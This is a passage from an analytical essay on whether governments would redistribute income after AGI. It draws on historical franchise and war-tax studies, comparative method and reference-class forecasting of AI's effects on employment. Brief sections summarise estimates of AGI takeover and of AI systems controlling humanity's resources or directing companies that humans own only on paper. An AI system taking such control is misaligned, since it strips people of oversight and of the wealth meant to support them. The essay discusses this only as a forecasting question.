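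An oil field also cannot move to another country when a government raises taxes on it, whereas an AI company may be able to move its profits or build its next data centre elsewhere. A post-AGI government could therefore find it harder than an oil state to collect the money, however much it wanted to share it.

### Income from capital or control of it

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the main proposals for sharing income after AGI by how much control they give citizens over the machines and companies that produce it. With a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash, and people influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. With a sovereign wealth fund, like the one OpenAI has proposed, the state owns shares and can also vote as a shareholder. With what the paper calls universal basic capital, citizens own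 the shares themselves and receive the dividends wherever the company moves.

In an extreme thought experiment, they imagine giving each citizen a "kill switch" that could shut down some piece of valuable equipment, though they warn that this could be very dangerous. The idea is that strikes work because workers can stop production, and people without jobs would need another way to stop it.

Trammell and Ho also give the case against worrying so much about control. Rich countries already make large payments to people whose work is worth little to employers, above all the elderly, and these payments need not end. That is a fair point, but most pensioners used to work, and the workers who pay for pensions expect to grow old themselves. Owners of AI companies would have no such reason to support people without jobs.

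People can spend cash on what they need, including shares if they want them. Trammell and Ho list three reasons why a government might hand out capital anyway: people may save too little, wide ownership may protect everyone from a powerful few, and a large fund can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers.

Alaska's fund comes closest of the oil precedents to a test of this question. Residents receive income from the fund but own no part of it, so legislators could cut the payment by voting for a smaller one. Shares in personal accounts would have been harder to cut. Gulf citizens have even less control, because they cannot vote out the rulers who decide what they receive. But legal ownership protects people only as long as the government enforces it. The foreign oil companies of the 1960s had contracts and owned the local firms that pumped the oil, but governments took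 over those firms anyway.

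## Comparative case studies of why governments have redistributed

Legal rights to income last only as long as a government upholds them, so it matters why governments have redistributed income in the past. Scholars mostly give four reasons: governments needed people's work or military service, they feared a revolt, the people who gained had votes, or ideas about fairness had changed. AGI would make people's work less necessary and might make revolts easier to crush, but people could still vote and argue about what is fair.

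### How to compare a handful of cases

Total wars and near-revolutions are rare, so much of the research compares a few countries in detail. John Stuart Mill set out the basic methods in *A System of Logic* (1843). With the method of agreement, a researcher takes cases that ended the same way and looks for the one circumstance they share. If several countries gave poor men the vote and had nothing else in common except unrest, unrest is the likely cause. With the method of difference, the researcher compares two cases that ended differently but are alike in every respect but one. If Parliament passed a reform in a year of riots and refused it in a quiet year when nothing else had changed, the riots probably caused it to pass. Mill doubted that either method could settle questions about whole societies, because no two nations are alike in all respects but one.

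Researchers who use the method of agreement are also tempted to select on the outcome, which means studying only cases that ended one way. Every country that built a welfare state had railways and newspapers, but so did many that built none. Someone who studies only the welfare states cannot tell which of their shared features mattered.

Process tracing means looking within a single case for evidence that a cause would have left behind, such as letters, minutes and the order of events. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named several of its tests in 1997. An explanation must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing adds little support. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, while failing one does little to weaken it. The two tests have different likelihood ratios, illustrated here with invented probabilities for the claim that ministers passed a reform because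 they feared revolt.

| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio if found | Ratio if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop: ministers knew of riots before they acted | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.125 |
| Smoking gun: a minister privately admits to acting from fear | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.8 |

Two sociologists objected to drawing firm conclusions from so few cases. Stanley Lieberson argued in 1991 that Mill's methods work only if causes always produce their effects, each outcome has a single cause, causes do not combine, and the researcher has recorded every case correctly. If unrest doubles the chance of reform, some governments facing riots will still refuse it, and a researcher who applied Mill's methods strictly would wrongly conclude that unrest has no effect. John Goldthorpe added in 1997 that countries influence one another, so five reforms may amount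 to one or two independent events. He also complained that comparative studies often fail to show how a cause produced its effect, a problem that process tracing tries to address.

### Fear of revolt and the right to vote

Nineteenth-century elites gave poorer men the vote even though they expected the new voters to raise taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain this as a way to make a promise of redistribution believable. In their model, poor people can threaten revolution only in some years, such as during a slump or after a lost war. The elite could offer them payments in such a year, but everyone knows the payments will stop when the danger passes. The vote lets poor people set taxes in quiet years too.

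Suppose a poor household earns 50 a year, the largest transfer the elite can pay adds 20, and a revolution would leave the household with 60 a year after the destruction. Suppose also that the household gives each year's income 90% as much weight as the previous year's. Its average yearly income without a revolution then depends on how often poor people can expect to be able to threaten one again.

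| What the elite does | 20% chance of a threat in any later year | 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pays transfers only in dangerous years | 55.6 | 62.8 |
| Nothing, and the poor revolt | 60 | 60 |
| Gives the vote, so transfers come every year | 70 | 70 |

When threats of revolution are rare, the poor gain more from a revolution than from temporary transfers, so the elite has to extend the vote to them. When threats are frequent, the poor can expect transfers often enough to accept them, and the elite keeps power. A strong movement may therefore win payments but not the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state decades before it became a democracy in 1919, whereas Britain and France extended the vote.

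By this reasoning, workers who expect AGI to end their leverage should press for lasting rights while employers still need their labor, rather than rely on later payments. But in the model, nobody can take the vote away once it is granted. France gave all men the vote after its 1848 revolution, took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and had a coup the next year.

The fullest historical evidence is British. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the 1832 Act, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". This is not conclusive, because a reformer addressing nervous landowners had every reason to present the bill as protection against revolution. The failure of reform in quieter years is better evidence. In the 1850s Lord John Russell proposed several times to extend the vote, and the Commons saw no need for it. After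 a slump and, in July 1866, riots in Hyde Park, the 1867 Act raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million.

Some historians attribute the 1867 Reform Act to party rivalry, since Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed it after helping to defeat a Liberal reform bill. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the Act increased the number of voters by 145% in the towns but by only 45% in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong, and that the party lost the next election. They accept that changed values mostly explain why women got the vote, which had little effect on redistribution between rich and poor.

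Their four main cases, Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, all ended with a wide franchise, though they mention that the American evidence is more mixed. This is selection on the outcome, but the refusals of the 1850s make it less of a problem, as do studies with more cases. *Workers of the World, Unite!* covers European countries from 1820 to 1938 and finds that revolutionary events in neighbouring countries made an extension of the vote more likely. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* gives the example of reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands after the revolutions of 1848 in France and Germany. Goldthorpe's objection still applies, however, because democratic ideas cross borders as easily as fear of revolution does.

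Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, avoid that problem by comparing places within England. In March 1831 the Commons approved the reform bill by 302 votes to 301, and Grey called an election that amounted to a referendum on it. In the months before, farm labourers had rioted across the countryside in the Swing riots. Aidt and Franck counted how many of 2,818 riots took place within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies. Constituencies with more riots nearby swung further towards pro-reform candidates. By the most cautious estimate, the riots explain about half of the national swing, and by others all of it. The same riots do not predict the result of the 1830 election, held before most of them happened, which suggests that riotous districts were not simply keener on reform to begin with.

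The rioters belonged to a class that got no vote in 1832. The 1832 Act gave the vote to men with property and raised the electorate only from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. Both main parties supported using force against the rioters, and in 1834 the reformed Parliament passed the New Poor Law, which cut their relief.

Acemoglu and Robinson also argue that votes led to redistribution. The share of British ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900, and between 1906 and 1914 a Liberal government introduced pensions and health and unemployment insurance. Their tax and inequality measures are weaker evidence. They report that taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, but that period includes the First World War. They also date the peak of British income inequality to about 1871, but Alfani (2024) finds in *Inequality in history* that inequality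 in Western countries grew almost continuously until 1914.

### War and taxes on the rich

The war may have mattered more than the vote, at least for taxes on the rich. In *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, Scheve and Stasavage collected top income and inheritance tax rates from 1800 to 2013 in twenty countries, mostly in Western Europe and North America. Before 1914 no country taxed high incomes at more than 10%, according to an interview with Scheve in Stanford News (2016). Hemel's review of the book, *Taxation as Compensation*, gives the comparison that best supports their case.

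| Average top rate of income tax | 1913 | 1920 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that raised mass armies | 4% | 63% | 59 points |
| Countries that did not | 10% | 17% | 7 points |

The gap was smaller in the Second World War, partly because countries that stayed out of the fighting also raised their rates sharply. Extending the vote did little by itself to raise top rates. In 1900 the top rate was lower on average in countries where all men could vote than in the others, and British top rates did not jump after any of the Reform Acts. High inequality did not lead to higher top rates either. A separate study by Juliana Londoño Vélez, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), similarly attributes progressive income taxation to wars in which more than 2% of the population served, and not to democracy.

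These findings are consistent with the claim that votes brought schools and pensions, since a government can pay for both by taxing everyone. Votes and war may also work together. According to Scheve, democracies where people believed strongly in equal treatment tended to respond most to mass mobilisation. Lieberson warned that Mill's methods handle combined causes badly, because neither cause looks powerful alone.

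Scheve and Stasavage argue that war led to heavy taxes on the rich because these taxes seemed like fair compensation. The state had conscripted young men but not wealth, and factory owners were profiting from wartime orders. In British parliamentary debates, the share of arguments about tax fairness that appealed to compensation rose from under 6% before the First World War to 62% during it. Another review of their book *Taxing the Rich*, from the Cato Institute, accepts the link between war and taxes but finds the evidence for this explanation weak.

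Hemel offers a rival explanation based on bargaining. Governments needed soldiers, and poorer people, who supplied most of them, could demand a lot in return. If so, politicians' speeches about fairness merely described concessions that people had won because they were indispensable. Both accounts depend on wartime sacrifice, so neither easily explains why the top American tax rate stayed above 90% for more than a decade after the Korean War ended in 1953.

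If bargaining explains the mass-army taxes, they give no reason to expect redistribution after AGI, because the state would need few soldiers. Scheve and Stasavage already expect drones and guided weapons to prevent a repeat of those taxes. If fairness explains the taxes, people could still argue that AI companies owe compensation for favours from the state, such as subsidies or permission to train on everyone's writing. Hemel doubts that such arguments carry over well to other cases, and agrees with Scheve and Stasavage that a bailout of Wall Street gives no reason to tax Silicon Valley.

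Two later studies examine why some warring countries taxed the rich more than others. *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin 2020) finds that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where the elite lacked the economic resources to prevent it. *War mobilization or war destruction?* (Haffert 2019) finds that top rates rose much less where the fighting had destroyed a lot of capital, because governments wanted owners to rebuild. These findings have opposite implications for taxing the rich after AGI. With plenty of AI and machines, governments would have less reason to keep taxes low to encourage investment, but owners would have more money to spend on stopping a tax.

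### Violence as the great leveller

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), Stanford historian Walter Scheidel widened the argument from war to catastrophe in general. In History News Network's *What Tames Inequality?*, he names four forces that have substantially narrowed the gap between rich and poor: mass warfare, communist-style revolution, state collapse, and deadly pandemics. Eaton (2017), in *Is catastrophe the only cure for inequality?*, quotes the book's conclusion that equality "with the rarest of exceptions … was only ever brought forth in sorrow".

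Long records partly support this. Alfani finds that inequality in the West has fallen substantially in only two periods since about 1300, the century or so after the Black Death and the decades from 1914 to the mid-1970s. Starting in 1347, the Black Death killed about half of Europe's people. Workers became scarce, so wages rose, and survivors inherited or bought land whose owners had died. In Toulouse, the Gini coefficient of wealth fell from about 0.75 in 1335 to 0.61 in 1398.

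But catastrophe was not enough by itself. The plague of 1630 killed about 35% of the people of northern Italy, yet inequality there kept rising, probably because rich families had by then found legal ways to pass on their estates undivided. Scheidel also points out that peasant revolts and urban risings usually failed, and that civil wars in developing countries tend to make incomes more unequal. Studies that begin with successful reforms leave out most of those failures.

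Levelling also differs from redistribution. A bomb that destroys a factory narrows the gap between its owner and the workers without giving the workers anything. When ordinary people did gain, as after the Black Death, it was mostly because their labour had become scarce, and AGI would make labour abundant. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Stanford historian uncovers a grim correlation between violence and inequality*, Scheidel thinks reversing the present trend towards inequality may be "nearly impossible". But that forecast is based on a record of few successes, and Hemel observes that someone writing in 1900 could have used the same kind of record to conclude that democracies would never tax the rich heavily.

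### Eight cases side by side

Putting successes next to failures shows how much these theories can claim. Several of the entries below are judgements that a historian could dispute.

| Who hoped to gain, or did | Did employers or the army need them? | Did the government fear unrest? | Could they vote? | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English farm labourers, 1830–34 | Mainly at harvest | Yes | No | No vote, and less poor relief |
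| Chartists, Britain, 1838–48 | Yes | Yes | Mostly not | Nothing at the time |
| British town workers, 1867 | Yes | Yes | Mostly not | The vote |
| German workers, 1880s | Yes | Yes | For a weak parliament | Sickness, accident and old-age insurance |
| Americans under the New Deal, 1933–38 | Less than usual, with about a quarter jobless in 1933 | Yes | Mostly | Relief jobs, pensions, union rights |
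| British people, 1945–48 | Yes, in war and in rebuilding | Little | Yes | National insurance and the National Health Service |
| Alaskans, 1982 | Not for the oil | No | Yes | A yearly dividend |
| American households, 2020 | Many had orders to stay at home | Little | Yes | Stimulus cheques |

The Chartists were a mass movement for the vote whose huge petitions Parliament rejected in 1839, 1842 and 1848. They have the same entries in the table as the town workers who won the vote in 1867. Either something outside the table made the difference, perhaps the slump of 1866 or the rivalry between the parties, or luck played a large part. In either case, unrest does not guarantee reform, and it is not always necessary. No movement demanded Alaska's dividend, which the state's governor, Jay Hammond, championed partly so that residents would defend the oil fund against spendthrift politicians.

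The table also shows that governments have helped people whose work employers did not want at the time. In 1933 American employers had far more workers than they could use, and in 2020 governments paid people to stay at home. This is the most encouraging result for anyone worried about AGI. The New Deal matters most here because its pensions outlasted the emergency, unlike the pandemic cheques.

In every case in the table, the people who gained could either vote or frighten the government. Eight selected cases cannot prove that this is a rule, and foreign aid is an exception, since rich countries send money to people who can do neither, though they send well under 1% of their income. The table has no column for ideas because every reform had advocates with plans and moral arguments, so a comparison like this cannot show how much the ideas mattered.

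The largest gap in the evidence is that all eight cases took place in countries that ran on human labour, even when particular people were idle. American politicians in 1933, for example, could expect the jobless to return to work and pay taxes. Mill's method of difference requires a similar country that did not depend on human labour, and none exists. Like the history of the oil states, these cases cannot show whether votes would be enough to secure redistribution once human labour was no longer generally needed.

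### Offers made in advance

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* also uses the New Deal and the British welfare state as its main evidence that people have to win social contracts through conflict. The essay adds that public demands would soon exceed any offer from AI companies. Left-wing Democrats already want rent control and state-run grocery shops, and after large job losses they might demand bans on AI in whole industries. The essay expects a real backlash to start once unemployment has risen by two percentage points and the public blames AI.

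The order of events only partly supports this account of the New Deal. Senator Huey Long's campaign to share out wealth and Francis Townsend's campaign for old-age pensions were both under way before Congress created Social Security in August 1935, so they pass the hoop test. The sit-down strikes, which the essay also lists among the pressures, fail it because the main wave began at the end of 1936, more than a year after Congress had passed both Social Security and the law protecting unions. The influence probably ran mainly from the union law to the strikes.

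The German case fits the argument even less well. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck designed workers' insurance to head off revolution, while banning socialist organisations. Workers did not accept it as a final settlement, and the socialist party kept growing, much as the essay's argument implies. Yet the insurance survived Bismarck, two world wars and several changes of regime. Britain's 1832 Act was also a concession that landowners wrote to suit themselves. In both countries, the powerful acted because of pressure from below but chose the terms themselves. An early offer from AI companies might therefore last and still have poor terms.

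The companies' leaders do make such offers. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, quote Dario Amodei as expecting a solution to involve "taxes on people like me". The essay's preferred policy is profit-sharing that starts only when unemployment rises. Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests a weakness in this policy, because the companies would have to start paying just when workers had lost much of their power to make them pay, so a law that voters could enforce would be safer than a company's promise.

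The essay is hopeful about a later bargain, but it also mentions a difference between the New Deal and AGI that counts against one. Roosevelt could act partly because the Depression had hurt the financial elite as well as farmers and the unemployed. Under AGI, output would grow while jobs disappeared, so the people paying for redistribution would be getting richer. Dorr and Shin found that elites could keep their taxes down in this situation.

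### Landowners who kept their land

Some writers on AI use the same period to ask whether owning property will protect people. Before the Industrial Revolution, small landowning classes held most of Europe's wealth and controlled its politics. They should have been best placed to profit from industry, but most lost their power within two centuries. By analogy, humans could own all the shares when AGI arrives and still end up with little control.

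The argument depends mainly on growth. Factories and railways earned far more than farmland, and much of the profit went to newcomers. No investor can buy a share of every new firm in advance, and managers usually know more about a business than its owners do. Small losses also compound. If the original owners keep 99% of their share of wealth each time new industries replace old ones, their share halves after 69 rounds. If they keep 95%, it halves after 14. Faster growth would make each round shorter.

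Critics reply that the descendants of European nobles are still rich on average. That evidence has its own selection problem, because families who stayed rich are easier to find than the French, Russian or Chinese families who lost everything. Among British landowners, families with land in London, such as the Grosvenors, became richer than ever, while many who relied on farm rents suffered when cheap American grain arrived in the 1870s.

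Politics also caused much of the British landowners' decline. Parliament increased the tax on inherited estates in 1894 and ended the House of Lords' power to block budgets in 1911, after most working men had gained the vote. Landowners therefore lost power partly for the same reasons that other people gained it. If the owners of AI companies are the equivalent of these landowners after AGI, their decline would be good for everyone else. It would be bad only if the equivalent of the landowners is all of humanity and the newcomers are AI systems.

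On that second reading, the comparison does not yet fit AI. Industrialists could own what they built and press Parliament for the vote, but today's AI systems cannot legally own anything, so the money they earn belongs to the people or companies that run them. An aristocrat whose managers had all been perfectly loyal would have kept the profits of the new factories. Human owners could do the same if AI systems reliably served them, but they could lose control if governments let AI hold property or if AI systems came to direct companies that people owned only on paper.

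## Forecasting from reference classes

Someone who compares eight reforms may have chosen them knowing how each one ended. Reference-class forecasting can avoid this problem. A forecaster defines a set of similar past cases, the reference class, and then counts how often each outcome occurred in it. That frequency, the base rate, is the starting estimate for the new case. The method works well for railways and bridges, but AGI has no obvious set of similar cases.

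### Books, curricula and railways

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) proposed the method in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US military's research agency. They had found that people making predictions concentrate on the details of the case in front of them and neglect how similar cases turned out. For example, if a builder faces five independent risks of delay, such as a strike, a late delivery or a storm, and each has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 41%. The builder may still expect to finish on time because each risk is unlikely.

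Their procedure has five steps, which they illustrated with a publisher forecasting the sales of a new book:

1. Choose a class of similar books, such as others on the same topic.
2. Find the average sales in that class, here 4,000 copies.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the new book, here 12,000.
4. Judge how well such estimates predict sales. A publisher who can pick the better seller from two manuscripts 80% of the time scores 0.6, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 1.
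5. Move the estimate towards the average accordingly. The gap between 4,000 and 12,000 is 8,000, and 60% of that is 4,800, so the forecast is 8,800.

If the publisher's impressions were unrelated to sales, the best forecast for every book would be 4,000. Kahneman and Tversky admitted that nobody had yet tested the procedure systematically.

Kahneman liked to illustrate the idea with a team he had joined to write a school curriculum in Israel. The team guessed the work would take between 18 and 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result.

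Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells this story and applies the method to public works. Rail projects had cost 44.7% more than forecast on average, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. Forecasts had not improved in 70 years. If bad data had caused the errors, overestimates would have roughly balanced underestimates. Flyvbjerg therefore attributes the errors to optimism and to planners deliberately underestimating costs to win funding. His remedy is to choose a class of finished projects, find the range of their overruns, and place the new project within that range.

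According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), planners first used the method in 2004 on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, and later on London's £16 billion Crossrail. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) lists the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland among the other places that have adopted it. The study also quotes Kahneman calling it the "single most important piece of advice" on accurate forecasting, though Flyvbjerg had used those words five years earlier.

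The method suits railways because governments have finished many of them and recorded both the forecast and the final cost, and because the same kinds of planners, with the same reasons to be optimistic, produce the next forecast. Flyvbjerg thinks the method helps most when a project is new to the people planning it but uses familiar technology. A city's first tram line is a good example, because other cities have built many. AGI would be new to everyone, and Flyvbjerg accepts that a suitable class is harder to find for new technologies and that the method may miss extreme outcomes that have no precedent. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example of a forecast with little or no relevant record.

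### Will a new technology permanently cut employment?

Even with a historical record, a forecaster has to decide which part of it to use. A novelist's third book belongs with the first two, with other crime novels, and with hardbacks in general, and each class may have a different average. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that versions of it affect all the main accounts of probability, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, though people often treat it as a difficulty only for those who define probability as a frequency. A forecaster therefore cannot avoid the problem by calling the estimate a personal opinion.

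Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that a major new technology, such as AGI, will permanently reduce human employment. The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, gives an estimate from a short record. If an outcome has occurred k times in n cases, its chance in the next case is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The formula is correct if the outcome has the same chance of occurring in every case and all possible values of that chance seemed equally likely at the start.

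One forecaster counts three great transformations: farming, steam-powered industry, and the spread of electricity and the combustion engine. None of them permanently cut human employment, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/5 chance that the next one will. Another forecaster counts 200 separate inventions, from the plough to the spreadsheet, and gets 1/202.

| Reference class | Cases | Permanent cuts | Estimate for the next case |
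|---|---|---|---|
| Great transformations, counting only human workers | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| Great transformations, counting draught animals as workers | 3 | 1 | 40% |
| Inventions, counting only human workers | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Inventions, counting draught animals as workers | 200 | 1 | 1% |
| Technologies able to do nearly all paid work | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The first and third estimates differ by a factor of 40, although both forecasters accept the same history. The choice of class also determines how much evidence they would need to change their minds. Someone who starts at 20% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 to reach 50%, while someone who starts at 0.5% needs a ratio of about 200.

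If horses count as workers, the record includes a permanent loss of work, because engines permanently ended most of what horses did. People who object that a horse is not a worker in the relevant sense may be right, but their objection depends on a claim about why humans kept their jobs, and counting past cases cannot support that claim. The human record is not entirely clear either. If Schneider is right that British women's paid employment did not regain its pre-industrial level until the 1980s, a strict forecaster might count industrialization as a permanent cut in paid work for women who lived and died in between.

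The steam engine, the power loom and the railway all belong to one transformation, so 200 inventions provide far fewer than 200 independent tests. Even a fairly common outcome could easily be absent from only three transformations. The estimates also depend on the starting assumption. A common alternative, which gives more initial weight to rates near 0% and 100%, lowers the first estimate from 20% to 12.5% and the third from 0.5% to 0.25%.

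The class in the last row matches AGI most closely but contains no cases, so its 50% comes entirely from the formula's starting assumption and reflects no evidence. Kahneman and Tversky described this trade-off. Narrowing a broad class removes cases unlike the one at hand but may leave too little data to use.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, a paper in the philosophy of science, finds that the problem becomes easier for someone who makes many predictions at once. An insurer can check whether its predictions hold on average across large groups of customers, even if it never settles which group any one customer belongs in. But the problem remains for a single case, such as the arrival of AGI.

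### Base rates for AI

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* is the fullest attempt to collect reference classes for AGI. It estimates the chance that AGI causes human extinction and the share of humanity's resources AGI might come to control. Neither is a forecast of jobs or income, though control of resources would affect whether people had anything to redistribute.

The classes include the effect of humans on other species, the power of governments and companies over individuals, earlier inventions, and defects in products such as cars and medicines. Freitas-Groff colour-codes the classes by how credible they are and gives some figures less weight. The estimates for extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The estimates for AGI's control of resources range from 5% to 60%, with averages between 16% and 26%.

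As in the employment example, forecasts based on earlier inventions depend on how the cases are grouped. Counting threatening inventions individually, Freitas-Groff estimates a 0.6% chance that the next one causes extinction, which implies a list of about 81. Grouping them into categories leaves about seven cases and raises the estimate to 6.3%. Neither list includes an extinction, because no one would have survived to compile it.

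Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough, and the weighted average it gives for AI's share of the economy, 30.5%, cannot be right because the individual forecasts run from 34.3% to 69.3%. The paper is more useful for showing where high and low estimates come from. Freitas-Groff concludes that the more people rely on the comparison with humans and animals, the more they should worry about AI.

The economist Robin Hanson uses a different reference class, the few occasions when growth suddenly became much faster. Yudkowsky summarises his figures in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and farming populations doubled every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years.

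In Hanson's series, doubling times became about 150 times shorter with the arrival of humans, 270 times shorter with farming, and 57 times shorter with industry, measured to the present. Another jump of similar size would give an economy that doubles every 3 to 14 weeks. Hanson's estimate was one to two weeks. In such an economy, even a tiny tax would soon raise enough to support everyone. But the series does not show who received the gains from earlier jumps, and it treats brain size, population and output as one quantity.

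### Sixty years of false alarms

Kahneman and Tversky suggested that when cases look too different to compare, a forecaster can change the quantity being forecast. New products may have little in common, but the percentages by which their costs exceed their budgets can be compared. Similarly, a forecaster thinking about jobs can ask how often people who predicted mass unemployment from new machines turned out to be right.

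The best-known American prediction about automation is from 1964, when a group including the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the chemist Linus Pauling sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum known as "The Triple Revolution". They expected computers and automatic machinery to end the need for most people to work, and they wanted every family to have a right to an adequate income. *The Cybernation Revolution*, an essay in the newsletter Free Systems, quotes their call for measures that "move radically beyond any steps now proposed". American unemployment was about 5% in 1964 and fell to 3.5% by 1969.

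Later warnings were no more accurate. Leontief compared workers with horses in 1982, shortly before unemployment began to fall. Jeremy Rifkin's 1995 book *The End of Work* predicted an economy with few workers, but by 2000 American unemployment was around 4%. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne classified 47% of American jobs as at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They estimated which jobs machines could do, not how many jobs employers would cut, so theirs was not a failed forecast of job losses, though people often cite it as one.

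If we leave out Frey and Osborne, none of the remaining three predictions came true, and the rule of succession happens to give 20% again for the next one. There are good reasons to distrust that number. People remember these three because they make good stories about experts being wrong, so the list may omit warnings that came true. Handloom weavers, for example, correctly told Parliament that machines were ruining their trade, though they were describing one occupation and not the whole economy. The class also groups predictions by what people feared, even though the machines they feared were very different. A 1964 computer could process a payroll but could not hold a conversation or write its own programs.

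*The Cybernation Revolution* treats the 1964 memorandum as a warning against overconfidence but doubts that it settles anything, because working with AI coding tools makes the present feel different. That feeling is weak evidence, since the signatories of 1964 presumably also felt that their time was different. The tools' capabilities are stronger evidence, and a count of past alarms does not include them.

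The false alarms are also relevant to redistribution. In 1966, President Johnson's national commission rejected the forecast of mass joblessness but still recommended a minimum income for families. The US government never adopted a general guaranteed income. Since the predicted unemployment did not arrive, we can't tell from this episode whether the government would have acted in response to it.

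### The 2026 forecasts

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* cites a survey of economists from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a proven record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted finished it, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Adjusting the economists' results for experience and region made little difference.

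Respondents gave an overall forecast, then one for each of three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI must also do the work as cheaply and reliably as people, though employers might still be slow to use it. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, and superforecasters gave it 12.6%.

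| Median forecast for about 2050 | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Yearly growth, rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Adults in the labour force, overall | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% | 60% |
| Adults in the labour force, rapid AI progress | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth, overall | 75% | 75% | 74.5% | 75% |
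| Wealth of the richest tenth, rapid AI progress | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

In 2025 about 62% of American adults were in the labour force, and the economy had been growing at about 2.4% a year. Even under rapid progress, with AI better than people at most tasks from 2030, the median economist expects growth in the late 2040s to be lower than the 4.1% average of 1951 to 1973. About 40% of the fall in the labour force expected under rapid progress also appears in the slow scenario, mostly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues attribute the rest, about 10 million lost jobs, to AI. Under rapid progress, economists expect workers' share of national income to fall from about 55% to 45% by 2050, and AI experts expect 40%. The economists' overall forecast is 50%.

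The economists disagreed more widely than the medians suggest. When Karger and colleagues combined their individual ranges for 2050 under rapid progress, the result was about a one-in-seven chance that under 45% of adults would be in the labour force, and a 10% chance of growth above 8.4% a year. The typical forecaster's range is probably too narrow as well. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people gave ranges they were 98% sure of, the true answer typically fell outside more than a quarter of the time. One reason was that experts assumed normal conditions and would say that "all bets are off" if those changed.

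Economists gave several reasons for expecting so little change. The most common was that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. Others were shortages of power and chips, trade wars, and historical base rates. Their forecasts are therefore already partly reference-class forecasts, and someone who cites the survey alongside the history of electricity is counting some of the same evidence twice. The economists may still be right that firms will adopt AI slowly, but slow adoption is a reason to expect a delay, and that reason weakens as the forecast extends to 20 years after the technology arrives.

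On redistribution, 37% of economists supported paying every adult $1,000 a month, funded by a 15% tax on goods and services, and 38% opposed it. Among the public, 48% were in favour. Economists thought the payment would reduce the labour force by two percentage points. Most of them (72%) supported retraining for displaced workers. Some respondents wrote that a basic income would become inevitable if AI progressed rapidly, but the survey did not ask how likely one was by 2050.

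### The quarrel over the outside view

Kahneman called a forecast based on similar cases the outside view, and one based on the details of the case being forecast the inside view. People who argue about AI have adopted both terms, but they disagree about what the research behind the terms supports.

Yudkowsky complains in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* that people use the term "outside view" to end arguments. The experiments supporting the outside view concern tasks such as homework. Japanese students who expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, as they had with earlier essays. Yudkowsky would trust the outside view only when a new case, like a student's next essay, differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other.

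Yudkowsky thinks AI fails this test, so each side can pick a class that suits it, which he calls "reference class tennis". One writer put the idea of an AI-driven "singularity" in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, none of which had come true. Hanson grouped it with the rise of farming and industry. Yudkowsky would have grouped it with the origin of life, but he preferred to reason about causes and make only weak, vague predictions.

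People can also support either side of the argument about redistribution by choosing a suitable reference class. An optimist can choose rich democracies with many pensioners, nearly all of which support people who no longer work. A pessimist can choose the oil-rich dictatorships in Ross's review, none of which had become a lasting democracy. The outcomes within each class are nearly uniform, but neither class includes a country whose whole economy could run without workers.

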